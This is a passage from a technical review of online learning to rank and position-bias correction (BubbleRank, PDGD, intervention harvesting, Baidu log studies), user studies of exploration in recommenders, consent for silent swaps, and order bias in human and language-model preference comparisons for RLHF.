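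The guarantee counts every pair equally, but some swaps harm users more than others. On Google's email and file search, nearly all the measurable harm came from moving the top result. BubbleRank, like FairPairs, moves that result down on a quarter of queries until clicks have established its position. In the earlier example with invented click rates, FairPairs could order a pair correctly 98% of the time after 1,000 displays, while BubbleRank would keep swapping it for about 28,000. A smaller margin would end the swaps sooner but raise the risk of making a wrong order permanent.

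To test the algorithm, Li and colleagues fitted three click models to logs from the Yandex search engine and simulated up to 5 million searches for each of 100 frequent queries. They compared BubbleRank with three algorithms that have no safety limit. The table shows how many of the first 100 pages broke BubbleRank's limit, on average:

| Algorithm | Cascade users | Cascade users who may click again | Position-based users |
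|---|---|---|---|
| BubbleRank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CascadeKL-UCB | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| BatchRank | 83 | 72 | 60 |
| TopRank | 84 | 71 | 57 |

BatchRank and TopRank shuffle the results heavily at first, which leads to fewer lost clicks later. In the early stages, BubbleRank lost fewer clicks than they did, but it lost more over the full 5 million searches.

BubbleRank is slowest when a very good result starts at the bottom, because the result can climb only one place at a time and each step depends on users who look that far down. In a simulation where the best of ten results started last, total regret roughly doubled each time the researchers halved the chance that users looked there.

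Li and colleagues also prove that total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries, so average regret per query falls towards zero. But the constants in the bound are so large that, even with the most favourable values for a page of ten results, it allows an average loss of about 1.8 clicks per query over 5 million queries. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how fast BubbleRank learns.

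Those simulations assume part of the result they are meant to test, because in all three click models each document has a fixed attractiveness and the best possible ranking lists the most attractive documents first. The click rates came from real Yandex users, but none of them ever responded to one of BubbleRank's swaps. The algorithm also learns about each query separately, so a query that people type a few hundred times would rarely get past the swapping stage.

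### Sampling the ranking from a distribution

Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2018), in *Differentiable Unbiased Online Learning to Rank*, introduced a method that also perturbs less as it learns, but applies what it learns to new queries. Pairwise Differentiable Gradient Descent, or PDGD, uses a model that gives each document $d$ a score $f(d)$ computed from its features. The engine draws the first result at random with probability

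$$P(d) = \frac{e^{f(d)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{f(d')}}$$

It then removes that document and draws the next result from the rest in the same way, until the page is full. If A scores 2 and B scores 0, A comes first 88% of the time. If learning raises A's score to 4, this rises to 98%. The engine therefore experiments a lot on queries where the scores are close and very little where they are far apart. Unlike BubbleRank, it places no limit on how far a result can move, and an untrained model that scores all documents equally fills the page at random.

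PDGD reads each click as a preference for the clicked document over every unclicked document above it and over the first unclicked document below it. These preferences depend on the shown order, so the method reweights them. Let $R$ be the shown ranking and $R^*$ the same ranking with the two documents exchanged. The weight is

$$\rho = \frac{P(R^*)}{P(R) + P(R^*)}$$

With scores of 2 and 0, A is above B on 88% of displays, and preferences from those displays get a weight of 0.12. B is above A on the other 12%, where preferences get a weight of 0.88. Frequency times weight is 0.105 for both orders, so they have equal influence, as if the engine had swapped A and B half the time. Inverse propensity weighting also balances the two orders, but its weights can be huge when swaps are rare, while here no weight exceeds 1. However, the model learns less from a pair as the pair's order becomes more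 certain. At scores of 4 and 0, frequency times weight falls to 0.018.

Oosterhuis and de Rijke prove that, for every pair of documents, the update on average favours the one that users prefer. Their proof requires that users click the better document more often than they would click the worse one if the two swapped places, a condition similar to the one behind FairPairs. But the theorem covers only the direction of the updates, not their relative sizes, so it does not guarantee the best compromise when a model cannot satisfy every preference at once.

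In their simulations, Oosterhuis and de Rijke compared PDGD with a dueling bandit, which tries small changes to its model, and with a method that mixes randomly chosen documents into the results. The table shows scores on Yahoo's dataset for linear models and users who often click irrelevant results. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant documents are near the top. The scores for the pages shown to users are averages over the first 10,000 queries, with more weight on the early ones.

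| Method | Learned order after 10,000 queries | Pages shown while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Dueling bandit | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Random insertions | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| PDGD | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Random insertions led to a better learned order than the dueling bandit, but users saw worse pages while the system was learning. The proposal to insert random documents so that every pair eventually gets compared could have the same drawback. PDGD did better on both the learned order and the pages users saw during learning.

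The simulated users in this experiment read from the top and stopped at some point after a click, so they had seen every document above a clicked one, as PDGD assumes. To find out how much this had helped PDGD, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2019), in *Optimizing Ranking Models in an Online Setting*, simulated users who looked at the result at rank $r$ with probability $1/r$, independently of the other ranks. These users also clicked almost at random, with probability 0.4 if a document they looked at was irrelevant and 0.6 if it was perfectly relevant. The next table shows the learned order's score after a million queries.

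| Dataset | Dueling bandit, perfect users | Dueling bandit, near-random users | PDGD, perfect users | PDGD, near-random users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 0.730 | 0.692 | 0.752 | 0.729 |
| Microsoft | 0.426 | 0.320 | 0.442 | 0.424 |
| Istella | 0.554 | 0.422 | 0.592 | 0.570 |

PDGD lost less than 0.03 on each dataset, so its assumption about what users have seen seems to matter little. But the noise in this test was convenient, because a more relevant document still got more clicks in every position and for every query. Misleading snippets, for instance, would break that pattern. Oosterhuis and de Rijke concluded that further simulations were unlikely to settle much more and called for tests with real users.

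### Why a fixed ranking is not enough

The argument for not changing what users see is based on inverse propensity weighting. If the chance $p_k$ that a user looks at position $k$ is known, an engine can train on ordinary logs by dividing each click at that position by $p_k$.

The difficulty is how to find $p_k$. Deliberate swaps can measure it, but an engine that wants to avoid them has to get it from its logs, and a log of unchanging rankings does not contain it. Imagine that an engine always shows A first and B second, and that users click A on 40% of displays and B on 10%. Here are two explanations:

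| Explanation | Looks at second place, relative to first | Relevance of A | Relevance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position makes no difference | 100% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Users rarely look at second place | 20% | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Both predict exactly the same clicks, but A is better under one and B is better under the other. More data of the same kind would not help, because it would fit both equally well.

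Varying the order a little is enough to tell which result is better. If the engine sometimes shows A in second place and users click it there on 20% of displays, they must look at second place half as often as first. B's relevance is then 0.10/0.5 = 0.20, so A is better. Without such variation, the engine needs an assumption from outside the log, such as a value of $p_2$ taken from another search engine.

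### Past changes of ranker as accidental swaps

Most search engines vary their rankings because their operators keep testing and replacing rankers. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal et al.) shows how to use this variation, a technique called intervention harvesting.

If one ranker puts a paper second for some query and another puts it fifth, an engine that picks a ranker at random for each search also randomizes where the user sees the paper, as in a swap experiment. The query needs to occur only once, because the engine can run both rankers on the logged query to find where the unused ranker would have put the paper.

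To compare positions $k$ and $k'$, the method collects every document that one ranker puts at $k$ and another puts at $k'$ for the same query. Some rankers may have served more searches than others. If the ranker that puts the paper second served 9,000 searches and the other served 1,000, the paper had nine times the chance of appearing second. The method therefore divides each click by the number of searches served by rankers that put the document in that position. If $\hat{c}_k$ is the total of these weighted clicks at position $k$, its expected value is

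$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{c}_k] = p_k\,r_{k,k'} \qquad \text{and likewise} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat{c}_{k'}] = p_{k'}\,r_{k,k'}$$

where $r_{k,k'}$ depends only on the relevance of the collected documents. It is the same in both equations, so the ratio of the two totals estimates $p_k/p_{k'}$.

In the arXiv experiment, where harvesting gave more precise estimates than swaps, the three rankers agreed on the rank of only 7% of documents, so nearly every page was informative. Google Drive's search was a harder test because its two rankers showed the same top five results three-quarters of the time, over two weeks and 877,689 queries. Only 244 query-document pairs linked first place with fifth, compared with 92,343 for fourth and fifth. The method fits all the positions together, so it could still compare first with fifth through the positions between them. Its estimates came close to those from an earlier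 experiment with deliberate swaps. A rival method that relied on a model of relevance was much less accurate on the same logs.

Agarwal and colleagues also report that random clicks on irrelevant documents hardly affected the estimates in simulations. This was nearly certain in advance, because the simulated clicks followed the formula the method assumes. The estimates' agreement with real swap experiments is much stronger evidence.

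Harvesting requires the choice of ranker to be independent of the query. A random A/B test meets this condition, but rankers used one after another may not. If a library replaced its ranker in September, just as students returned, the old and new logs would contain different kinds of searches, and a difference in clicks could not be attributed to position alone.

When the condition holds, harvesting exposes users to no changes beyond the tests the company was already running. The engine can also repeat the estimate for different kinds of search without altering more pages, and *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) extends the method to position bias that varies with context. But harvesting reuses perturbation more than it avoids it, since some people still saw the results of an untested ranker. It also can't help with a document that no ranker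 has ever put where people look, because there are no clicks to correct.

### Similar documents in place of swaps

An engine may be able to separate relevance from position without moving any documents, if its designers assume that similar documents are similarly relevant. This idea matters for the two-tower models described earlier, which are common in industry. These models compute a relevance score from a document's features and add a score for its position.

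Hager and colleagues analysed in 2025 when these models can recover the right scores. Two versions of a model that predict the same clicks can differ in only one way. For each rank $k$, one version may add some amount $\Delta_k$ to the position score and subtract it from the relevance of everything shown there. Now suppose that documents with nearly the same features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, appear at ranks 1 and 2 for different queries. If $L$ limits how quickly relevance can change with the features, then

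$$|\Delta_1 - \Delta_2| \leq 2L\,\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert$$

The more similar the documents are, the closer the two amounts must be. If enough similar documents link all the ranks in this way, every rank shifts by the same amount, which does not affect the order of the results.

In simulations where a two-tower model generated the clicks, models of the same form recovered the position bias even from rankings that never changed. Their assumption about how clicks arise was therefore true by construction. The estimates went wrong when Hager and colleagues hid 36 of the 136 document features from the model while the engine's ranker still used them. The ranker could then place documents according to the hidden features, and the model attributed some of those features' effect to position. The error shrank as the rankings became more random. The researchers could remove the part of the error that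 came from the ranker's choices by weighting each display by the inverse of how often the document appeared at that rank, but this did not work for rankings that never changed.

Real engines often use information that later models lack, such as undocumented business rules. Adding features to the model would reduce this problem, but fewer documents would then be close matches. Occasional random changes help with both problems, so they are useful even to an engine that learns mainly from its logs.

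### A direct comparison of correction and intervention

*To Model or to Intervene* (Jagerman, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2019) compared inverse propensity weighting with PDGD on a million simulated searches from Yahoo's dataset. Both started from a ranker trained on 1% of the labelled queries. PDGD changed the rankings as it learned, while the weighted methods learned from the starting ranker's logs. The weighted methods also used the exact probability that a user looked at each position, which a real search engine would have to estimate.

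The ten types of simulated user differed in how noisily they clicked, how steeply their attention fell with rank, and whether they could see anything below the tenth result. The table shows which approach learned the better ranking:

| Simulated users | All results visible | Only the top ten visible |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, with no position bias | About equal | PDGD |
| Little noise, attention falls as $1/r$ | Weighting | PDGD |
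| Near-random clicks, attention falls as $1/r$ | PDGD | PDGD |
| Either level of noise, attention falls as $1/r^2$ | PDGD | PDGD |

Weighting did worse when users could see only ten results because no weight can make up for clicks that never happen. More surprisingly, when users clicked almost at random, the weighted methods ended up worse than the ranker they had started from, even though all results were visible, the probabilities were correct, and the estimates were provably unbiased.

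The likely reason is variance. When attention falls as $1/r^2$, users look at the tenth result 1% of the time, so a click there is weighted as 100 clicks. Suppose users click a document half the time when they see it. To estimate this rate with a standard error of 0.1, the engine needs about 25 displays in first place but about 5,000 in tenth. For near-random users, the click rates of an irrelevant document and a perfect one differ by only 0.2, so an error of 0.1 is large. Clipping the largest weights might have helped, but Jagerman and colleagues did not try it.

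PDGD's pages were worse than the starting ranker's at first, but became better within 1,000 searches for perfect users, 2,000 for users whose clicks had little noise, and 21,000 for users who clicked almost at random. A large search engine would reach 21,000 searches quickly, but the arXiv engine used to test FairPairs would have needed about six weeks.

In another version of the experiment, the weighted methods deployed their newly learned ranker after every 200,000 searches. This worked well when clicks had little noise, especially if users saw only ten results, and one of the weighted methods gave users better pages than PDGD because it added no random changes. When users clicked almost at random, the updates made things worse, because each new ranker was trained on clicks gathered using the previous poor one. Frequent updates can therefore replace random perturbation in favourable conditions,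 but a search engine needs a way to check a new ranker before relying on it.

Jagerman and colleagues had expected interventions to speed up learning but found no sign of this. Where PDGD and weighting reached similar quality, they took about the same number of searches. PDGD's advantage was that it kept improving under conditions where weighting failed.

An engine can combine learning online with learning from logs. *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2020) presents an estimator that works on existing logs but also accounts for any changes to the ranker while the clicks were being collected. In partly simulated experiments, it benefited greatly from such changes, which earlier methods for learning from logs could not use.

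### Correction on Baidu's real logs

In these simulations, users click according to relevance ratings from human judges, and the researchers score the learned ranking by the same ratings. A method that learns what users click will therefore tend to score well in simulation, but it may not when the clicks come from real users.

The Chinese search company Baidu has released a dataset of more than 1.2 billion real search sessions, with separate relevance ratings by experts. In the original experiments, correcting for position bias brought almost no benefit, but those experiments used a fixed estimate of the bias from a software library instead of measuring it. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) repeated the work more carefully in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, training on about 1.8 million sessions and testing on 6,985 queries with expert ratings.

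Three versions of intervention harvesting and one model-based method all found a strong position bias of similar shape. Correcting for this bias made the models better at predicting clicks but did little or nothing for the quality of the rankings, which depended far more on the choice of document features and training objective.

The researchers also trained six language models from scratch to rank the results. In the table, a higher score means a better ranking according to the experts, and a random order scores about 6.69.

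| Training objective | No correction | Inverse propensity weighting | Position bias learned jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each result separately | 7.25 | 6.30 | 7.46 |
| The whole page at once | 8.48 | 7.45 | 7.80 |

Weighting lowered the score in both rows, and the best click-trained model had no correction. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But a standard formula that matches words in the query to words on the page beat every model trained on clicks, corrected or not.

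One possible reason is that experts and users wanted different things. In the live arXiv trial, users were the judges, and a ranker that corrected for position bias won 61% of the queries that were not ties. On Baidu's data, experts were the judges, so a ranker could become better for users and still score lower. The test data also differed from the training data. Only 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training logs, and the experts rated documents from the top 1,000 candidates, while the clicks came from the top ten.

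Hager and colleagues think it unlikely that the logs lacked the variation needed to separate relevance from position, because four methods gave similar estimates. This agreement is only partly reassuring because, as they acknowledge, the variation probably did not come from random choices. Baidu may have moved a page up for the people most likely to want it. The page would then get more clicks in the higher place partly because those users liked it more, and all three versions of harvesting would exaggerate position bias in the same way. Random swaps would have ruled this out, but we can't tell from the logs how much better a ranker trained on data from such swaps would have been.

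## User studies: what interventions cost people and what they yield

Logs record what people clicked, but not whether an altered page annoyed them or made them trust the system less. Several researchers have therefore asked people directly, mostly people who were choosing a film to watch. Some of them also tested changes to the interface, which can get more feedback without offering anyone a worse film.

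### How many random films people tolerate

Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, asked more than 600 people to find a film on an invented streaming site. People could save candidates to a shortlist, and a panel recommended five more films based on what they had saved. Across six conditions, the researchers replaced zero to five of these recommendations with random films. A real system would explore more selectively, but they wanted to test the worst case.

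Microsoft's article about the study, *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn*, reports that one or two random films had no significant effect on how relevant, helpful or transparent people found the recommendations, but many random films lowered all three ratings significantly. People also clicked and saved recommended films nearly as often when one or two were random, but much less often when more were. Kim (2021) gives the study's thresholds as percentages in *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems*. People tended not to doubt a list that was up to 40% random, while more than 60% seriously damaged their opinion of it. In a panel of five, two random films are therefore safe, four are too many, and three is borderline.

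We would expect a sharp drop if people need only one good suggestion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a personalised film appeals to someone half the time and a random film one time in ten. With no random films, a panel of five contains at least one appealing film 97% of the time. Two random films lower this to 90%, four to 67% and five to 41%. Each replacement lowers the chance more than the one before, because fewer personalised films are left to make up for it.

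This reasoning applies less well to a page of search results, where people focus on the top. In Google's email and file search, moving the first result down one place measurably harmed users, even though every result was still on the page.

"No significant effect" is also compatible with a modest effect. If each person saw only one condition, each condition had about 100 people, and a comparison of that size would often miss an effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. The study does show that heavy exploration is bad for the system as well as for users, because when people stop interacting with the recommendations, the system loses the feedback it was exploring to get.

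### Getting more feedback from the same films

In *Improving Recommender Systems Beyond the Algorithm*, Schnabel, Bennett and Joachims (2018) kept the choice of films the same and changed how people found out about them. This was the preprint of the 2019 paper in which Schnabel and colleagues argued that the field had neglected such changes. They drew on information foraging theory, which compares people looking for information to animals looking for food. According to the theory, people follow cues that suggest they will find something useful, and they follow fewer cues when each takes more effort.

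The researchers recruited 578 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 444 valid responses. Each person chose a film twice, from two different sets of 1,155 films. Each film appeared as either a poster alone or a poster with the title, year, genre and star rating. To read more, people either hovered over the film or clicked a button. Each person used two of the four combinations, which differed in either the information shown or the way to get details.

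To measure the quality of the feedback, Schnabel and colleagues asked people to rate how much they would like to watch various films, on a scale from 1 to 7. Films that people had hovered over for less than half a second scored about as low as films they had never been shown. Films hovered over for one to two seconds scored about 4. Those hovered over for more than two seconds scored higher, with no significant difference from films people had clicked. These relationships were much the same in every version of the interface. The researchers had expected better descriptions to improve the quality of the feedback, but found no such effect.

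The quantity did change. The table shows the average number of clicks and long hovers per session, which the researchers counted as positive feedback:

| Shown with each film | Details on click | Details on hover | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster only | 3.34 | 4.93 | 48% |
| Poster and description | 3.59 | 4.89 | 36% |

Both increases are significant. The paper reports them as 32% and 27%, apparently from dividing each difference by the larger number. The interface got more feedback per visit without making people take longer to decide or browse more films.

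Hovering also scored better on a standard workload questionnaire in every respect except time pressure. Participants preferred it, most often because they found it more intuitive or less effort. Some disagreed, and 13% said clicking let them concentrate on one film at a time.

Descriptions involved more of a trade-off. People preferred having them and found the task less demanding with them. Without descriptions, people who could hover for details made more hovers of at least half a second (11.1 per session, compared with 8.6 with descriptions), but the number of long hovers and clicks did not rise significantly. These people were probably checking basic facts that the description would have given them. A designer who counted every hover as useful data might remove the descriptions, which would make the site worse and yield very little extra information.

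Swapping items at random makes clicks fairer to compare, but shows some people a worse order. The hover interface makes details easier to read for everyone and involves no randomness, but it doesn't change the order, so it does nothing about position bias. In this study the newest films came first, and a film that nobody scrolled to got no feedback, however easy it was to read about.

The two could work well together. If a film site that swapped neighbouring films also got 36% to 48% more feedback per visit, and the extra feedback was equally informative, it would need 27% to 32% fewer displays to collect the same number of votes, so fewer people would see a film in the wrong place. But the researchers measured only the feedback and didn't train a recommender on it to check whether the recommendations improved.

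### Designing the interface and the algorithm together

Schnabel and colleagues conclude that interface designers and machine-learning specialists should work on a system together. Usually, designers test whether people like an interface, and specialists then treat the data it produces as given. The researchers propose that designers also measure the quality and quantity of feedback during ordinary user testing.

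In *Using Shortlists to Support Decision Making and Improve Recommender System Performance*, Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2016) designed an earlier example, the shortlist, so that people wouldn't have to remember the films they were considering and the system would have a record of them. The 2018 preprint reports that shortlists raised satisfaction and doubled feedback in sessions where people had them.

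The stronger reason for designing the two together is that the same action can mean different things in different interfaces. Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues showed this in *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation* (2020), using a news site that recommended four articles at a time. People had five minutes to build a reading list for a flight, and could "like" articles to influence the recommendations. In some versions, hovering over the like button previewed how the recommendations would change. In others, the recommendations changed right after each like, after every third like, or never. The researchers also varied whether the site highlighted the changes. They interviewed 11 people in a laboratory and collected 567 valid responses online.

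Eight of the 11 laboratory participants preferred the preview, and nine liked the delayed updates least. Yet online, the delayed versions got the most likes, averaging 7.5 and 8.5 per person, compared with about 4.8 when updates were immediate. In interviews, people said they kept clicking because they wanted the recommendations to change, and some felt obliged to. A company that looked only at likes would conclude that its least popular design was its most engaging, and a learning algorithm would treat clicks made out of impatience as signs of interest. When the researchers also counted long hovers over the like button and additions to the reading list, all the versions had similar totals.

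With the preview, people who hovered over the like button for at least a second were less likely to click it. Schnabel and colleagues think this shows that people became more selective, which would make each like more informative. That may be true, but the preview also gives people a new reason to hover, so the proportion of hovers that lead to a click would fall even if people liked exactly the same articles. The total number of likes did not differ significantly from the version with immediate updates. The researchers suggest treating articles that people previewed and then chose not to like as negative examples. This could add evidence that ordinary likes don't provide, though someone may decline because of the other articles in the preview and still enjoy the one they were considering.

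### What a ten-minute task leaves out

Participants in the interface study earned $1.80 for about ten minutes' work. They picked a film they didn't have to watch, on a site they would never use again. They could not switch to a competitor, and they never received the better recommendations that their feedback might have made possible. A single session cannot show whether a random film that is easy to ignore once would become irritating every evening, or whether it would introduce someone to a genre they come to love.

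The rules for excluding participants may also hide some harm. The interface study excluded people who rated their chosen film 3 or lower out of 7, and Kim's experiment had a similar rule. Such rules remove careless participants, but also anyone the interface led to a poor choice.

Longer experiments on real services have given mixed results. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 1,859 active users of MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommendation site, over six weeks and then three more months. Some users got an extra row of more varied recommendations, some got the row plus a slider to control the variety, and some got neither. Among people whose past ratings covered a narrow range of films, those with the slider logged in 8.3 times a month, compared with 5.7 for those with neither (p = 0.003).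 Among people with broader tastes, those with the slider added 0.69 films per session to their wishlists, compared with 1.03 for those with neither (p = 0.047). The researchers compared three interfaces on seven measures, in two groups and two periods, so a few such differences would appear by chance. The wishlist result in particular could easily be one of them.

*PinEqualizer* (Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a long-running experiment at Pinterest, an image-sharing site. One group of users saw only content that existed before the experiment began. The other group also saw new content, which the system had to try out on people to learn who liked it. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed an equal amount of content at random from the second group's pool. Trying out new content had a short-term drawback, but its long-term benefit in keeping users seems to have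 been larger. However, people may have kept coming back because there was something new to see, so the benefit may not extend to swapping two existing results. Pinterest also limits its exploration by no longer testing an item once it has attracted enough engagement, or once even an optimistic estimate of its appeal is too low.

Exploration may be least welcome to new users, about whom a system has most to learn. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, found that people with short histories sooner reached the point where more novelty stopped helping. But they worked from old records of film ratings and music listening, and one of their main measures was whether the recommendations included whatever the person chose next. Nobody saw the recommendations, so the result is better evidence about prediction than about tolerance. *Exploration on Demand* (2025) found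 a similar pattern, but its judges were language models, not people. They preferred ten-item lists without exploration 62% of the time when users had a history of only ten items, and lists with exploration 61% of the time when users had a history of fifty.

### When a small change has a large effect

Even a tiny change to what people see can matter if the system learns from their response. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed a week-long campaign in 2022 on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform slightly boosted videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. It did this for a random tenth of its users, and stopped for each person once one of the videos had appeared. The average user's feed contains about 400 videos a day.

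The campaign backfired. In a sample of 200,000 users, the group that received the boost had 14.75% more late-night use and 2.18% more total use during the campaign. Its late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later.

Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign acted as accidental exploration. In their account, the recommender had been showing some people less celebrity content than they wanted, and their response to the reminders corrected this. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the treated group's feed contained slightly more games, anime and sport, and slightly less news, than the control group's. This supports the explanation, but people may also have formed a habit of staying up late, which the recommender would then have learned from.

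The effect is surprisingly large, given that the boost raised the share of people who received a reminder by only 16 percentage points. If the whole effect came from those additional people, one short video nearly doubled their late-night use. Still, the platform assigned people at random and the two groups were alike beforehand, so the increase is hard to dismiss.

The exploration succeeded by the usual commercial measures, since the system learned what people would watch and they watched more of it. But it did harm when judged by the campaign's own aim. Swapping two search results is much less likely to have such an effect, because the engine would have shown both anyway. Still, a study that measures only the immediate downside of an altered page would miss this kind of harm.

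### Consent and disclosure

The researchers who searched arXiv during the FairPairs test did not know that the engine was altering their results. There is a case for telling people about such experiments even when they do no serious harm, because users reasonably take a ranking to be the engine's best guess at what will help them, and a swap presents a different order as if it were that guess. Kim calls the common practice of mixing exploratory items into recommendations a form of deception. The person who sees the altered page may also get no benefit from it, since the improved ranking helps later searchers.

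Defenders of silent swaps can fairly argue that the unswapped page isn't neutral, since its order is also a guess and search companies change their rankings all the time without asking. This doesn't fully answer the complaint about honesty, because an engine that swaps two results with very different scores is showing an order that it rates as worse. If the scores are nearly equal, there is hardly a best guess to misrepresent. Algorithms that swap only while the order is uncertain are therefore easier to defend than ones that swap everything forever.

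The defence that small swaps do little harm seems right for results further down the page, and people tolerated one or two random films out of five. It is less convincing for the top result, where the harm was measurable. A person who clicks a worse result without noticing the swap has still lost something, and cannot complain about it.

Telling people which recommendations are random need not ruin the data, and may even improve them. Kim had 94 people choose a film with each of two interfaces. One showed two panels of recommendations, in which 40% of the films were random and unlabelled. The other had one panel of genuine recommendations and one labelled as random.

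| Average per person | Random films hidden | Random films labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions with random films | 0.97 | 1.71 |
| Interactions with recommended films | 3.78 | 3.88 |
| Overall satisfaction (0 to 4) | 3.01 | 3.30 |
| Agreement that the system can be trusted (0 to 4) | 2.94 | 3.17 |

All the differences are significant except the one for recommended films. When the random films were disguised, several people complained that the recommendations looked random, so the disguise did not always work.

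Kim recommends revealing exploration instead of hiding it, but the open version in the experiment did more than label the random films. It also gave people a full panel of genuine recommendations and let them ignore the random films or seek them out. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from that choice. Testing the effect of disclosure alone would require showing people the same mixed list with and without labels.

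Labels would also defeat the purpose of a swap. If a search engine marked two results as exchanged, people could correct for it, and their clicks would no longer show how they respond to each result in the lower position. A general notice avoids this problem. MovieLens told all the participants in its experiment, including those whose pages stayed the same, that they might see different content from usual, so any effect of the notice was similar in every group. On a search engine, such a notice might make people trust the top result less, and the engine would then measure a weaker position bias than in its ordinary logs.

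Asking people to opt in would respect their wishes more fully, but volunteers may search differently from everyone else. Random swaps would still give a fair comparison among the volunteers, and comparing their clicks on unaltered pages with other people's could show how typical they are. There might well be enough volunteers to measure position bias, but there would rarely be enough to rank the results of an uncommon query. An opt-out would keep more of the data, but many people would never read the notice, so their silence would be weak evidence that they agreed.

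## Choosing which answers people compare when training language models

Developers of a language model have more control over what people see and judge than developers of a search engine, because the model writes the answers it shows, whereas a search engine can only rearrange existing documents.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

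Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model of choice. If two answers have scores $r(y)$ and $r(y')$, the chance that a person prefers $y$ is

$$s = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

When the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 2 raises it to 88%, and a gap of 4 to 98%.

Developers can intervene in these comparisons by randomising the order of the answers, by sampling an answer the model would not normally give, or by generating many answers and showing the pair that should teach the model the most. Paid annotators make some of the comparisons, and ordinary users make others. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers and asked which they prefer. The image generator Midjourney offers several pictures for each prompt and learns from the one the user selects.

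### Shuffling the two answers

Randomising the order of the two answers is the closest equivalent to a swap in FairPairs. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a free add-on for a popular code editor that shows programmers two completions from different models, one above the other. Programmers press tab to accept the upper one or shift and tab to accept the lower one, or they ignore both and keep typing. The upper completion may benefit from its position and its easier shortcut, so the add-on puts the two in random order. Over three months, it collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users.

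To see why shuffling works, suppose that answer A's score exceeds B's by $d$, and that being first adds $b$ to an answer's score. If each order is equally likely, people choose A with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b)\big]$$

Since $\sigma(d-b) = 1 - \sigma(b-d)$, this is above one half exactly when $d+b > b-d$, that is, when $d > 0$. So the better answer wins on average, however strong the position bias is. Every choice counts as a vote, whereas FairPairs discards clicks on the upper result.

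But shuffling does not remove all the effects of the bias. With $d = 1$ and $b = 2$, people choose A 61% of the time instead of 73%, and a reward model that ignores position would estimate a gap of only 0.45. Developers can avoid this error by recording the order and estimating $b$ as well.

To save money, developers often use language models as judges, but these also have position biases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer more than 60% of the time. Human judges in that dataset preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time, but this is weak evidence that people are unbiased because it may only reflect the researchers' shuffling.

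A fixed order can also make a judge look much better than it is. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports that a learned evaluator seemed to agree with people on 95.2% of test pairs when the preferred reply always came first. To find out why, the study scored each pair in both orders. If $s(c,r)$ is the evaluator's preference for the first reply when the chosen reply $c$ comes before the rejected reply $r$, then

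$$\text{content} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(c,r) - s(r,c)\big], \qquad \text{order} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[s(c,r) + s(r,c)\big]$$

On average, the order of the replies had 1.5 times as large an effect as their content. An evaluator with this ratio and a bias towards the first reply would choose whichever reply came first, so it would be right in one order and wrong in the other.

Correcting such a bias matters most when the bias is large. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that pick a score from a list and varied the order of the list. Balancing the order detectably improved the judges' agreement with people in 8 of 12 tests, mainly for the most biased judges, and never reduced agreement.

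Speed can bias a comparison too, since people may favour whichever answer appears first. Copilot Arena therefore waits for both completions before showing either. *BigCodeArena* (2025), a site where people compare programs and the results of running them, does the same.

### How much one comparison can teach

Some pairs of answers are much more useful to compare than others. Suppose that the score is linear, $r(y) = w^\top\phi(y)$, like the utility in the preference perceptron, and let $z = \phi(y) - \phi(y')$ be the difference between the two answers' features. Let $c$ be 1 if the person chooses $y$ and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the choice is $c\log s + (1-c)\log(1-s)$, and its derivative with respect to the weights is $(c-s)z$. The variance of $c$ is $s(1-s)$, so the expected information in the comparison is

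$$I = s(1-s)\,zz^\top$$

With a single feature, this is $s(1-s)z^2$. Information adds up over independent comparisons, and the variance of the estimated weight is roughly one divided by the total. The next table shows how $s(1-s)$ changes with the score gap when the feature difference stays the same.

| Score gap | Chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer | $s(1-s)$ | Comparisons needed to match 100 ties |
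|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 238 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 1,415 |

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare a choice between a clearly better answer and a worse one to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. Answers with equal scores can also be uninformative if they are nearly identical. The difference between their features, $z$, is then close to zero, and halving it divides the information by four.

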